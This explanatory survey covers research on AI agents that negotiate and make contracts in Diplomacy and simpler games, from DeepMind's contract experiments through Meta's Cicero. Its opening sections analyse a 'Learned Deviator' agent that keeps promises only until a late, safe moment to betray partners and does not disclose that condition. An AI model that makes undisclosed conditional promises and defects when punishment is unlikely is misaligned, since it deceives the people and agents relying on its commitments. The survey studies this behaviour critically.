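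It would be more informative to count only the turns on which φ was above zero, when the Conditional Deviator would have cheated, because that would show how often the agent passed up an immediate gain. The agent's compliance rate on those turns must be lower than 99.8%, since it never breaks a contract on the others.

The agent's restraint also depends on the partners it was tuned with, which did punish cheating. Baseline Negotiators never punish anyone, so the same grid search among them would presumably have chosen thresholds that let the agent cheat far more often. The thresholds are fixed, and the agent can't detect whether punishment is still a threat. If the researchers moved the tuned agent into a group of Baseline Negotiators, it would still wait for a safe moment to cheat, even though none of them would ever punish it.

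The Learned Deviator is in one respect less deceptive than its name suggests. Like the other deviators, it waits until after signing to check whether a breach would benefit it, so it never signs a contract as a trap. But it doesn't disclose that it will keep a promise only until it sees a good enough opportunity to break it. An honest agent would tell its partner about that condition or make promises without it.

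### Could the punishers themselves change?

The Sanctioning Agents in these games follow a fixed rule. If they could learn, they might stop keeping their contracts or stop punishing agents that break them. Kramár and colleagues examined both possibilities and concluded that a population of Sanctioning Agents is at a near-equilibrium, where an agent can gain only a little by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

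The Learned Deviator makes such a gain. Its advantage of 0.21 percentage points under Mutual Proposal is the largest the researchers' grid search found, which doesn't rule out larger gains from strategies outside the grid.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* interprets games of one agent against six in evolutionary terms. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist invasion by a rare newcomer with a different strategy. If the Learned Deviator really wins more often than the Sanctioning Agents around it, their strategy isn't evolutionarily stable. If agents copied whoever wins most, patient cheats like the Learned Deviator would slowly become more common.

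Sanctioning could disappear even if every agent keeps its contracts. Sanctioning Agents and Baseline Negotiators then play identically and win equally often, so Baseline Negotiators could replace Sanctioning Agents by chance. The change would not affect play until a deviator arrived, when too few Sanctioning Agents would be left to make breaking contracts unprofitable.

If breaches do happen, an agent that wants to win has a reason to stop punishing. Suppose the Learned Deviator takes one of France's centres on turn 82. Punishing the Deviator lowers France's chance of winning and can't undo the breach. France may have good reason to weaken a dangerous neighbour, but it would do that to some extent without a punishment rule. Any punishment beyond that would hurt France and benefit the players who stay out of the fight, so France too would rather leave it to someone else.

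The threat of punishment deters the Learned Deviator only because the researchers tuned that agent against opponents that always punish a breach. If Sanctioning Agents could reconsider after a breach, they might decide that punishing wasn't worth it, and deviators tuned against them would then cheat sooner. Game theorists call a threat credible if carrying it out would be in the player's interest when the time came. The threat in DeepMind's experiments is reliable because the researchers programmed the agents to punish, which doesn't make it credible in quite this sense.

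People sometimes punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off. Rational choice theory, which assumes that people act in their own interest, predicts that such sanctions won't improve cooperation. Grimalda, Belianin and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Sanctions and international interaction improve cooperation to avert climate change*, using a game in which people from different countries tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster. They found that sanctions did improve cooperation. Human players may therefore sustain punishment better than agents that aim only to win, though a climate game, in which everyone loses if cooperation fails, is very different from Diplomacy.

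### Why cooperation is more stable in a repeated game

Kramár and colleagues contrast their result with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperation can be fully stable. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

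If the players know how many rounds they will play, cooperation breaks down. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in the last round. Since both will defect then, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, point out that always defecting is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in this case. Their model instead assumes that after each round there is a probability *w* that the two players will meet again.

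Cooperation can then pay. Suppose a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, much as DeepMind's defensive agents respond to a breach for the rest of the game. A partner that keeps cooperating can expect a total of 3/(1 − w) points. A partner that defects now gets 5 points immediately and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good if

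3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ 1/2

For example, when *w* is 0.9, cooperating brings an expected 30 points and defecting brings 14, but when *w* is 0.2, defecting brings more, at 5.25 points compared with 3.75.

Diplomacy has no fixed last turn, so the argument from the last round doesn't apply directly. But players can tell when the game is close to ending. Once Italy has 16 of the 18 centres it needs, it is unlikely to have to deal with France for another ten turns. In the model, this means *w* falls as the game goes on, which fits the Learned Deviator's late breaches.

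Betrayal in Diplomacy can also weaken the victim's ability to retaliate, unlike defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who loses a centre to a breach may have to disband a unit that would have helped punish it. The Learned Deviator's ψ reflects this because it measures the partner's strength after the breach.

The biggest difference is probably how much a player gives up by punishing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who punishes gives up nothing, because defecting is also the best reply to a partner who will defect from now on. In Diplomacy, a Sanctioning Agent often has to punish with a move that is worse for itself. This explains why the threat of punishment can sustain itself in the simpler game and may not in Diplomacy.

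Kramár and colleagues' experiment with the Learned Deviator also shows only one side adapting. The six Sanctioning Agents trust their partners as much on turn 82 as on turn 1, however many games they lose to late betrayals. If they could learn, they might stop relying on contracts after turn 80. A deviator would then have to cheat earlier to surprise them, and they might become cautious earlier still. It is uncertain whether this would continue until cooperation collapsed, because mid-game contracts benefit both sides. Bachrach and Kramár say only that such pressures can gradually erode cooperation.

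### Reputation and other remedies

As one remedy, Kramár and colleagues suggest having the same agents play many games together. A late breach would then have consequences even if it won the current game. The earlier results give a rough idea of their size. Under Propose-Choose, an agent did about 8 percentage points worse when it was the only player without contracts. If the Learned Deviator cheats in 5% of its Propose-Choose games, it gains about 2.4 points from each breach. It would lose more than three times as much in a single later game in which nobody would deal with it.

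Each of the other players also loses less by refusing to deal with a known cheat than by attacking it, because they give up only one possible partner. But this works only if players can recognise the cheat from one game to the next, which would be difficult if it could return under a new name. If the series had a known length, the players would also face the same problem in the last game.

The researchers also mention trust and reputation systems, which record how agents have behaved. These could support indirect reciprocity, in which an agent treats others according to how they have treated third parties. In DeepMind's experiments, only the victim of a breach responds to it. If Germany also refused to deal with Italy after Italy betrayed France, Italy could no longer choose a victim just because the victim was too weak to retaliate.

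Human societies also have courts, which can order compensation for a broken contract. With a court, a player would not have to sacrifice its own position to punish a cheat, because someone outside the game would enforce the contract. Conditions would also be closer to those in DeepMind's original experiments, where no agent could break a contract.

Kramár and colleagues tested none of these remedies, and they acknowledge limits on how far their punishment results apply elsewhere. Their agents need to know the exact rules of the game, and they communicate through simple protocols instead of ordinary language. The networks were frozen, so the researchers could test whether an agent would benefit from changing its rule, but the agents could not develop new ways of playing in response to each other. A deviator that could retrain its networks might learn to weaken a partner for several turns before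 betraying it, and its partners might learn to recognise this.

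## Agents that learn to negotiate and sign contracts in simpler games

DeepMind's researchers designed the Diplomacy agents' negotiation procedure by hand, so the agents never learned how to make an offer or when to keep a promise. In smaller games, researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere have used reinforcement learning to teach agents these skills. These agents learned from rewards alone, with no human games to copy, while their partners and rivals were also learning.

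### Why selfish agents ignored each other's messages

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, had pairs of agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had its own values for the items, from 0 to 10, which the other couldn't see. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The limit varied randomly between 4 and 10 turns, because an agent that knew it was making the last offer could demand nearly everything.

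The researchers gave the agents two ways to communicate. In the first, each agent saw the other's proposals, and an accepted proposal was binding. In the second, called cheap talk, the agents exchanged strings of symbols that had no meaning at first. When they had only cheap talk, the agents still made proposals but couldn't see each other's, so each had to accept or refuse a division without knowing what it was.

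Self-interested agents learned to bargain when they could see proposals. In one game, the agents had five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry to divide. Each pepper was worth 8 points to both agents, each cherry was worth 7 to agent A and 3 to agent B, and the strawberry was worth 1 to A and 2 to B. A began by asking for three peppers, four cherries and more strawberries than there were. By the fourth turn, B was asking for four peppers and one cherry, which would give A 37 points and B 35.

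When selfish agents could communicate only through cheap talk (non-binding messages), they demanded the whole pool of items every turn and mostly repeated a single symbol. Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to guess from these messages how much each agent valued the items. It guessed 21% of agent A's values and 25% of agent B's correctly, compared with 20% without the messages.

Agents rewarded for the pair's total did learn to use cheap talk. They reached 99% of the highest possible total, compared with 95% without communication. In these pairs, B's messages revealed its values, which the network now guessed correctly 81% of the time.

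Selfish agents achieved 75% of the highest total with cheap talk and 77% with no communication. The total is a poor measure of how well selfish agents bargain, because one agent that takes everything often collects most of the value. In the example above, A would have got 76 points by taking the whole pool, more than the combined 72 points they would get under B's offer.

Cao and colleagues point to an older result in game theory that communication breaks down once the players' interests differ enough. They also suspect that their agents ignored messages because agents that couldn't remember earlier games couldn't punish a lie. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) cites another study in which cheap talk failed among selfish learners.

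These agents also had to invent a language while learning to bargain. Language models already have one, and in the competitive rounds of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), talking first raised the joint efficiency of pairs of models from 18.0% to 63.2%. Selfish learners' failure to use cheap talk may therefore result as much from how they learn as from their interests.

In another experiment, one agent negotiated with a community of ten. When a selfish agent that moved first could see proposals but not who made them, it got 81% of what it could have taken from the community's only prosocial member. When its partners had name tags, it got 96%. Identifying agents may discourage cheating by giving them reputations, as suggested in the last section, but it can also help a selfish agent find a generous partner to exploit.

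### Learning to return a favour

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used two kinds of agent. Innovators care only about their own reward. Imitators also lose reward if they treat others better or worse than the innovator does. To make that comparison, an imitator needs a measure of how "nice" an action is:

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

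Here V(s) is the imitator's expected future reward when the innovator is in situation *s*, and Q(s, a) is that expected reward given that the innovator takes action *a* there. A positive difference means the action helps the imitator. The program adds up these scores over the game, giving recent actions more weight, and penalises the imitator by the square of the difference between its total and the innovator's.

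In a two-player game called Coins, a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour takes 2 points from that player. If both players take every coin they can reach, about half will be the wrong colour and their combined reward will average zero. The imitator learned to recognise the harm. It gave an innovator an average niceness score of −0.35 for taking a coin of the other player's colour and about zero for taking one of its own colour. Pairs with an imitator earned more than two selfish learners, but did not match an earlier method that switches between a fully cooperative policy and a fully selfish one, probably because the earlier method's responses are easier to learn from.

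The researchers also tried two games with one innovator and four imitators. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and not at all once a patch is bare. On average, selfish agents picked their apples a tenth of the way through the game, while even picking would average halfway. Groups with imitators picked more sustainably and collected more. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. The innovator learned to start cleaning trips, and the imitators joined in.

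When the researchers put several copies of the trained Cleanup innovator together without imitators and let them keep learning, the copies soon cleaned much less. The innovator had cooperated because the imitators made it worthwhile. The imitators reciprocated because the researchers rewarded them for it, so the experiment doesn't show that selfish agents would reciprocate on their own. The niceness measure also requires all players to have the same actions and payoffs.

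### Why independent learners miss an alliance

In a zero-sum game, an alliance can benefit its members only at other players' expense. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies the smallest games in which this can happen, which have three players and two actions.

In their Matching game, suppose the actions are red and blue. If all three players choose the same colour, each gets 1/3. Otherwise, the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. If player 3 always chooses red, the other two face these payoffs, with player 1's first:

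| | Player 2 chooses blue | Player 2 chooses red |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses blue | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| Player 1 chooses red | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

The pair does best if both choose blue. But suppose player 2 chooses blue with probability *x*. Player 1 can then expect:

- blue: x/2
- red: x/2 + (1 − x)/3

Player 1 does better with red by (1 − x)/3 unless player 2 is certain to choose blue. Even if *x* is 0.9, player 1 gets 0.45 from blue and about 0.48 from red. A learner therefore shifts towards red, which makes red more attractive to its partner too. Hughes and colleagues found that both players ended up always choosing red and getting 1/3 each, unless they started by always choosing blue.

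A binding contract between players 1 and 2 to choose blue would remove the risk, because neither would have to guess what the other will do. Each would get 1/2 with the contract and 1/3 without it, a gain of 1/6. Player 3 would lose the 1/3 it would otherwise get.

In Matching, fear rather than greed stops the players from cooperating, since neither gains by letting down a partner who chooses blue. In a second game, Odd One Out, the problem is greed. A player whose colour differs from the other two wins everything, and if all three match, each gets 1/3. If player 3 always chooses red, the other two would do best to take turns choosing blue. Instead, both learn to choose blue every time, so player 3 always wins. A contract that let a coin toss decide which of the two chose blue would give each of them 1/2 on average.

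Such dilemmas are common. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 three-player games at random, and in 54% of them one player could create a dilemma for the other two by sticking to a fixed strategy.

### Learning to sign a contract

The researchers tested contracts in a longer game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each, and on every turn a player must give one of its chips to another player or discard it. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins a reward of 1, which tied players share. Two players who swap all their chips finish with at least five each and can tie for first, but each would do better by receiving chips without giving any.

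Independent learners soon discarded every chip, which led to a three-way tie. When the researchers replaced one player with a program that copied the first learner's actions, that learner began giving the program chips. The learner could take advantage of a partner that reciprocated, but three learners playing together did not learn to reciprocate.

On every turn, each player could submit a contract that named a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two players submitted identical contracts, the program blocked every action except the agreed ones, much as masking does for the Diplomacy agents. Two agents that could sign contracts learned to swap chips and consistently tied for first, leaving the third player with nothing. When all three could sign, they competed to be in the winning pair.

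In another version, players could break a contract. They had six time steps to do what they had promised, and the program took 1 point from any player that failed, as much as a player could earn by winning outright. This penalty made it hard for agents to learn to sign contracts. Agents act randomly early in training, so they break most of their contracts and learn that signing leads to penalties. By the time they can keep a contract, they have stopped making any. To prevent this, the researchers made the agents offer random contracts with a probability of at least 50% during training.

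The agents first signed contracts to discard chips and only later learned to sign contracts to swap them. They still gave each other fewer chips than agents with binding contracts did, probably because they sometimes broke their agreements.

### Dividing the gain

In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) studied games in which partners must agree on how to divide a reward, unlike in Gifting, where the rules split it equally in a tie. Each of five agents has a weight, and a team can win a fixed reward if its members' weights add up to at least 15. In the Propose-Accept game, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepts, the agreement is binding. If anyone refuses, either another randomly chosen agent makes a proposal or the game ends and no one gets anything.

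The researchers compared the results with the Shapley value, a standard measure of a fair share. Imagine the agents joining a team one at a time in random order. In this game, an agent's Shapley value is the probability that its arrival turns a losing team into a winning one. For agents with weights of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the values are:

| Weight | Share of total weight | Can win as a pair with | Shapley value |
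|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.3% | nobody | 6.7% |
| 6 | 17.1% | 9 | 15.0% |
| 7 | 20.0% | 8 or 9 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 22.9% | 7 or 9 | 23.3% |
| 9 | 25.7% | 6, 7 or 8 | 31.7% |

The agents with weights of 7 and 8 have the same value because each can form a winning pair with either of two partners. As in the Diplomacy negotiations, an agent's bargaining power depends on the other deals it could make.

After 500,000 training games, the agents' average rewards were close to their Shapley values. When some agents were much stronger than others, the strong ones got less than their Shapley values and the weak ones got more. Telling the agents everyone's Shapley values did not change this pattern, so they probably weren't just misjudging their own strength.

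The learned agents also did better than two simple hand-written programs, getting 20.3% of the reward on average. A program that divided the reward by weight got 17.8%, and one that used Shapley values got 18.5%. Five agents sharing one reward can't average more than 20%, so the 20.3% figure must be slightly too high. Bachrach and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully designed program might beat their agents.

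In another version, agents formed teams by moving to the same area of a grid. When the strongest agent started farther from the meeting areas, its share of the reward fell because the others had time to agree without it. The Shapley value does not account for such practical obstacles.

### Paying others to cooperate

Selfish agents will sign a contract that only fixes actions if it makes each of them better off. In Cleanup, no selfish agent would agree to clean the river all day while the others ate the apples. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) instead used contracts that transfer reward, so the apple eaters can give some of their reward to the cleaner. Agents can still take any action, but the contract changes how much reward they get for it.

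The simplest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a contract under which a player who defects pays the other 1.5 points. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Rewards without the contract | Rewards with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
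| Defects | Defects | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

With the contract, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Each gets −1 with the contract and −2 without it, so both prefer to sign.

Christoffersen and colleagues' main theorem generalises this example. It applies when one particular agent proposes a contract before the game, any other agent can veto it, and everyone can see the full state of the game. Contracts must be able to specify a payment at signing and large enough transfers for every combination of state and actions. Under these conditions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no player could gain by changing strategy at any point in the game, which rules out threats that a player wouldn't carry out. A much smaller set of contracts is enough if players can always tell from the state after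 each turn who broke from the plan.

The proof depends on what the proposer can keep. If W* is the highest possible total and Vⱼ is what player *j* would get without a contract, the proposer can get at most

W* − (the sum of Vⱼ over all the other players)

because anyone offered less than Vⱼ would use their veto. The proposer can reach this limit with a contract that makes deviating unprofitable and collects the rest of the gain at signing. It therefore benefits from making the total as large as possible.

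In the Prisoner's Dilemma, W* is −2 and the partner gets −2 without a contract, so the proposer can get 0 by adding a signing fee of 1 point to the contract in the table. The partner still gets −2, and the proposer keeps the whole gain. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unfair and suggest limiting transfers, though that may lower the total. They also show that the theorem can fail if several agents can propose contracts.

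The theorem is of little use in a zero-sum game like Diplomacy, where every outcome has the same total reward. Any player can also veto a contract, so a pact between France and Italy against Germany would need Germany's consent.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested their contracts in five games with two, four or eight agents, including Cleanup, Harvest and a traffic game in which an ambulance can give cars some of its reward to let it through. Standard reinforcement learning found the best outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma but had trouble in larger Cleanup games. The researchers therefore split training into two stages. The agents first learned to play under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which contracts to propose and accept while their play stayed fixed.

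In Cleanup, Harvest and the traffic game, agents trained this way generally did at least as well as a single program trained to control all of them. The exception was two-agent Harvest, where the agents had so much space that selfish learners did best.

The researchers decided in advance what each contract would reward or punish. In Cleanup, for instance, the agents could choose only the size of the payment, between 0 and 0.2, for each piece of waste removed. They learned how much to pay but did not have to discover that cleaning was worth paying for.

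### Training agents to commit

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes agents trained to make commitments without transferring any reward. On each turn, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The program carries out the plan if all the agents commit; otherwise, they all choose their actions freely.

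This makes it safe to commit to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since an agent is bound only if its partner is too. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium and that no other equilibrium is better for either player. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if one agent always refuses to commit and defects, the other can do no better than defect as well. Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it covers every subgame-perfect equilibrium, but it requires transfers.

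An agent in this system learns separately what to propose, when to commit and how to act without an agreement. When it adjusts its proposals, it takes into account how they change the other agents' willingness to commit. Standard methods miss this effect because they treat the other agents as part of the environment. Zhu and colleagues report that their system earned higher rewards than several alternatives, including contracts with reward transfers. But an agreement needs everyone's consent, so two players could not use this system to ally against a third.

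More recent experiments let language models write their own terms. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested contracts ranging from computer code to ordinary language and found that these could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did. In *CoopEval* (2026), each model drafts a contract and the group votes on which to use. These models work out more of the deal themselves than the agents in Cleanup, which only set a price.

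In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple program that made concessions. The models also failed to include terms for different circumstances, although they could have written them in ordinary language. The study does not answer how to train models to negotiate better contracts and keep them.

### Who enforces the contract

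Binding contracts solve the problem of cheating in these games because the program running the game enforces them. It blocks forbidden actions in Gifting, carries out the joint plan in Zhu and colleagues' system and pays each team member the agreed share in Propose-Accept. It detects every breach, never makes a mistake and takes nothing from the players for enforcing the contract. Even when a player is fined in Gifting, the other players lose nothing, whereas DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents often had to weaken their own position to punish a cheater.

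Transfers of reward depend on enforcement just as much. Christoffersen and colleagues' agents can't break a contract, because the program changes their rewards automatically. If the players had to make the payments themselves, a player who defected would also have a reason not to pay the 1.5 points it owed. The contract would have replaced a promise to cooperate with a promise to pay, which would still need to be enforced. Hughes and colleagues suggest studying how contracts could arise and last among learning agents without built-in enforcement.

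## How Meta's Cicero negotiates in English, and how it differs from DeepMind's agents

Meta's researchers described their agent Cicero in the journal *Science* in December 2022. Cicero plays by the ordinary rules of Diplomacy. It exchanges private messages in English with people, and nothing binds either side. DeepMind's agents, by contrast, used a formal protocol and, at first, contracts that no agent could break. Much of Cicero's planning comes from earlier agents that Meta's researchers built for no-press Diplomacy.

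### SearchBot: an equilibrium for every turn

The first of these agents was SearchBot, which Gray and colleagues built in 2020, when the company was still called Facebook. It starts from a policy network that imitates the better players in 46,148 human games and improves on it by searching before each move. DeepMind's Sampled Best Response takes the likely moves of the other six players as given and looks for a good reply. SearchBot instead lets all seven players adjust to one another:

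1. List the most probable order sheets for each player, usually five for every unit the player has.
2. Start with each player choosing at random from its list.
3. Draw one order sheet per player, and calculate how each player would have done with every other sheet on its list.
4. Make the sheets that would have done better more probable, and repeat steps 3 and 4 between 256 and 4,096 times.
5. Draw the agent's own orders from the final probabilities.

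Step 4 uses regret matching. A move's regret is the total amount by which it would have beaten the player's current mix of moves. The program chooses each move with probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero.

The Burgundy example shows two rounds of this. France can keep its army in Marseilles to support the attack on Burgundy (A) or send it to Spain (B), and starts by playing each 50% of the time. In the first round the neighbours hold, so A is worth 0.20 and B 0.26, and the mix is worth 0.23. The regrets are −0.03 and +0.03, and France switches entirely to B. In the second round, Germany moves to Burgundy and Italy to Marseilles, so A is worth 0.14 and B 0.07. A's regret rises by 0.07 to 0.04, B's stays at 0.03, and France now plays A 57% of the time. Italy updates its probabilities in the same way, so if France often leaves Marseilles empty, Italy attacks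 it more.

Gray and colleagues entered SearchBot in 116 anonymous games on the website webDiplomacy.net. It scored 26.6%, against 14.3% for an average player, and ranked 17th of 901 no-press players. They also invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses in games where one person played against six copies of a program. The two experts averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against SearchBot's imitation network without search, and 5.7% against SearchBot. They played SearchBot last, when they had the most practice. Each average covers only 35 games, but the drop is large.

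Most of the scores below come from sum-of-squares scoring, in which a player who doesn't win outright gets

Cᵢ² / (the sum of Cⱼ² over all players)

where Cᵢ is the player's number of supply centres. If three players finish with 16, 12 and 6 centres, they score 58.7%, 33.0% and 8.3%. Seven equal players would still average 14.3%.

### DORA: strong play that doesn't fit with people

SearchBot learned its candidate moves and its judgement of positions from human games. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) removed the human data. Its agent, DORA, starts with random networks and plays itself. On every turn it computes an approximate equilibrium, much as SearchBot does, and the researchers train the networks to predict the equilibrium moves and their value.

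An untrained network rarely proposes good moves. In one position, only two of Austria's possible sets of orders can dislodge a crucial French unit, and a random draw has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding either. DORA therefore makes small changes to moves it already rates highly. It picks a location on the map, gives new random orders to the units around it, and keeps the changed set as a candidate if it does better against the current equilibrium.

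In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA beat top human players. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, which is much harder to play. The results were very different with seven players, where one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%, but one DORA among six SearchBots scored only 11.0%, less than an equal share. Against six DipNets, one DORA scored 22.8%, while one SearchBot scored 49.4%.

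DORA even did badly with a second DORA that the researchers had trained in the same way from a different random start. The two agents differed only in the habits they had developed. One copy of the first scored 7.5% when playing with six copies of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% with six copies of the first.

This is the problem of incompatible equilibria again, and it can arise even between players who want the same alliance. If France and Italy want to take Munich together, one has to attack and the other has to support the attack. Agents that train together can settle on either arrangement, but if a French agent from one group meets an Italian agent from another, both may attack, with neither supporting the other. Training an agent more against copies of itself won't correct this, because the copies share its habit and the mismatch never occurs.

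There is no particular reason to expect agents trained through self-play to learn human conventions. Language is the clearest example, since agents that learned to message each other without seeing human text would almost certainly not end up writing English.

### piKL: a penalty for unusual moves

Pure imitation produces weak play and pure self-play produces play that people can't coordinate with. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a compromise called piKL. It searches for good moves as SearchBot does, but each player now maximises

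Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is player *i*'s policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its moves, and π₋ᵢ is the policies of the others. The first term, uᵢ, is the player's expected result. The anchor policy, τᵢ, comes from a network that imitates people. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the player's policy is from the anchor:

D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ) = the sum over all moves *a* of πᵢ(a) × log( πᵢ(a) / τᵢ(a) )

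It is zero if the player chooses exactly as people do, and it grows as the player puts more probability on moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets how much weight this term gets.

If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy under this rule has a simple form:

πᵢ(a) is proportional to τᵢ(a) × exp( Qᵢ(a) / λ )

where Qᵢ(a) is the expected result of move *a*. In an invented example, people in France's position play move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, although A is worth 0.17 and B is worth 0.20.

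| λ | How often piKL plays B |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 69% |
| 0.001 | Almost always |

At λ = 0.01, copying people has no penalty and scores 0.173. Always playing B has an expected result of 0.20 but a penalty of 0.023, so it scores 0.177. Playing B 69% of the time scores about 0.181, which is better than both. If the anchor gives a move zero probability, that probability stays at zero, however high the move's expected result.

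In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues found that search with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network, and scored 1.4 times as much as that network against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, the agent beat ordinary search by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

The penalty improved the score even though it discourages some good moves, because piKL applies it to every player in the search and so also changes how the agent predicts its opponents will move. Without the penalty, the search predicts the moves of calculating opponents, but the six imitation networks in this test behaved like people.

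### Diplodocus and the tournament with people

The next agent, Diplodocus, uses piKL during self-play as well as during the game. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) kept the anchor policy fixed throughout training, so the agent could improve without drifting far from human habits. Its value network learned to estimate the value of positions assuming that strong but human-like players would continue the game.

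Diplodocus also allows for players who follow human habits to different degrees. When it predicts the others' moves, it draws λ from a range, usually 0.0001 to 0.1, so the simulated players vary from those who mostly look for the best move to those who mostly do what people normally do. It then chooses its own move with λ at 0.0001, which leaves it almost free to play whatever works best against that mixture.

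The researchers tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid the players by the hour to remove an incentive to collude. The rankings cover the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
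|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 50 |

Training penalized both versions of Diplodocus for departing from human play, and the penalty was stronger for High. BRBot learned only to beat the imitation network, so its strategy is suited to people who play exactly as that network predicts.

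The scores of the three best agents have standard errors of about 4 percentage points, so their order is uncertain. Bakhtin and colleagues say the result doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. DORA's result is more informative. DORA had beaten top players at the two-player game, but it got roughly an equal share of the score in games with six people, as the experiments among programs had suggested.

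The researchers also gave three expert players records of the tournament games with the agents' names hidden. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, and all three named one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

### Teaching a language model to write for a plan

Cicero combines this kind of planning with a language model. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues used 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, 40,408 of which included conversations, totalling 12,901,662 messages. They further trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, already trained on internet text, to predict the next message in these games from the conversation, the board, recent orders and the player's rating.

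A model trained only in this way would write what a typical player might write, whether or not that helped Cicero's plans. The researchers therefore added another input, called the intent, which contains the moves planned for Cicero and its conversation partner. For example, if the intent includes Italy moving into Bulgaria with Austrian support, the model might write a request for that support. The planner has already selected legal and sensible moves, so the language model doesn't have to.

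The game records contain messages but not intents, so the researchers had to add the intents themselves. They couldn't use players' end-of-turn orders, because a player may have lied or changed plans after writing the message. Instead, they trained another network to predict orders from conversations, using only cases in which an automatic check judged that the player had not lied about their orders. To label a message, they gave this network the conversation up to that point, followed by an invented line suggesting that the players had agreed.

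In one example, England offers to use its North Sea fleet to support France's unit in Belgium. France replies that the unit is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move. The network labels England's first message as support for Belgium to hold, which is what it proposed, although the final agreement was different. On a small test set, the labels matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

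Expert players rated messages for 126 game situations, before any filtering, and the added information clearly improved them:

| Model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| With the board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| With the board and intents | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Even the full model contradicted the board in about one message in eight, which is why Cicero also needs filters.

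### One turn, step by step

During each negotiation period, Cicero goes through these steps many times:

1. Predict each player's moves. For every other player, an imitation network estimates what that player and Cicero will do, given the board, recent orders and the conversation between them. A version of piKL then adjusts these estimates towards moves that would benefit the players. The program handles each pair separately because Germany can't react to a message that only Italy has seen.
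2. Allow for hidden agreements. Other players also coordinate in private. The program draws 1,000 sets of orders from its separate predictions and gives more weight to sets in which the players' moves fit together in the usual ways.
3. Plan its own move. The program looks for the order sheet that does best against these predictions, with a small penalty for moves people would be unlikely to make after the same conversation.
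4. Fix an intent. Cicero's part is the move it has just planned. For its partner, the program considers only moves that the partner seems likely to make and picks the one that is best for Cicero.
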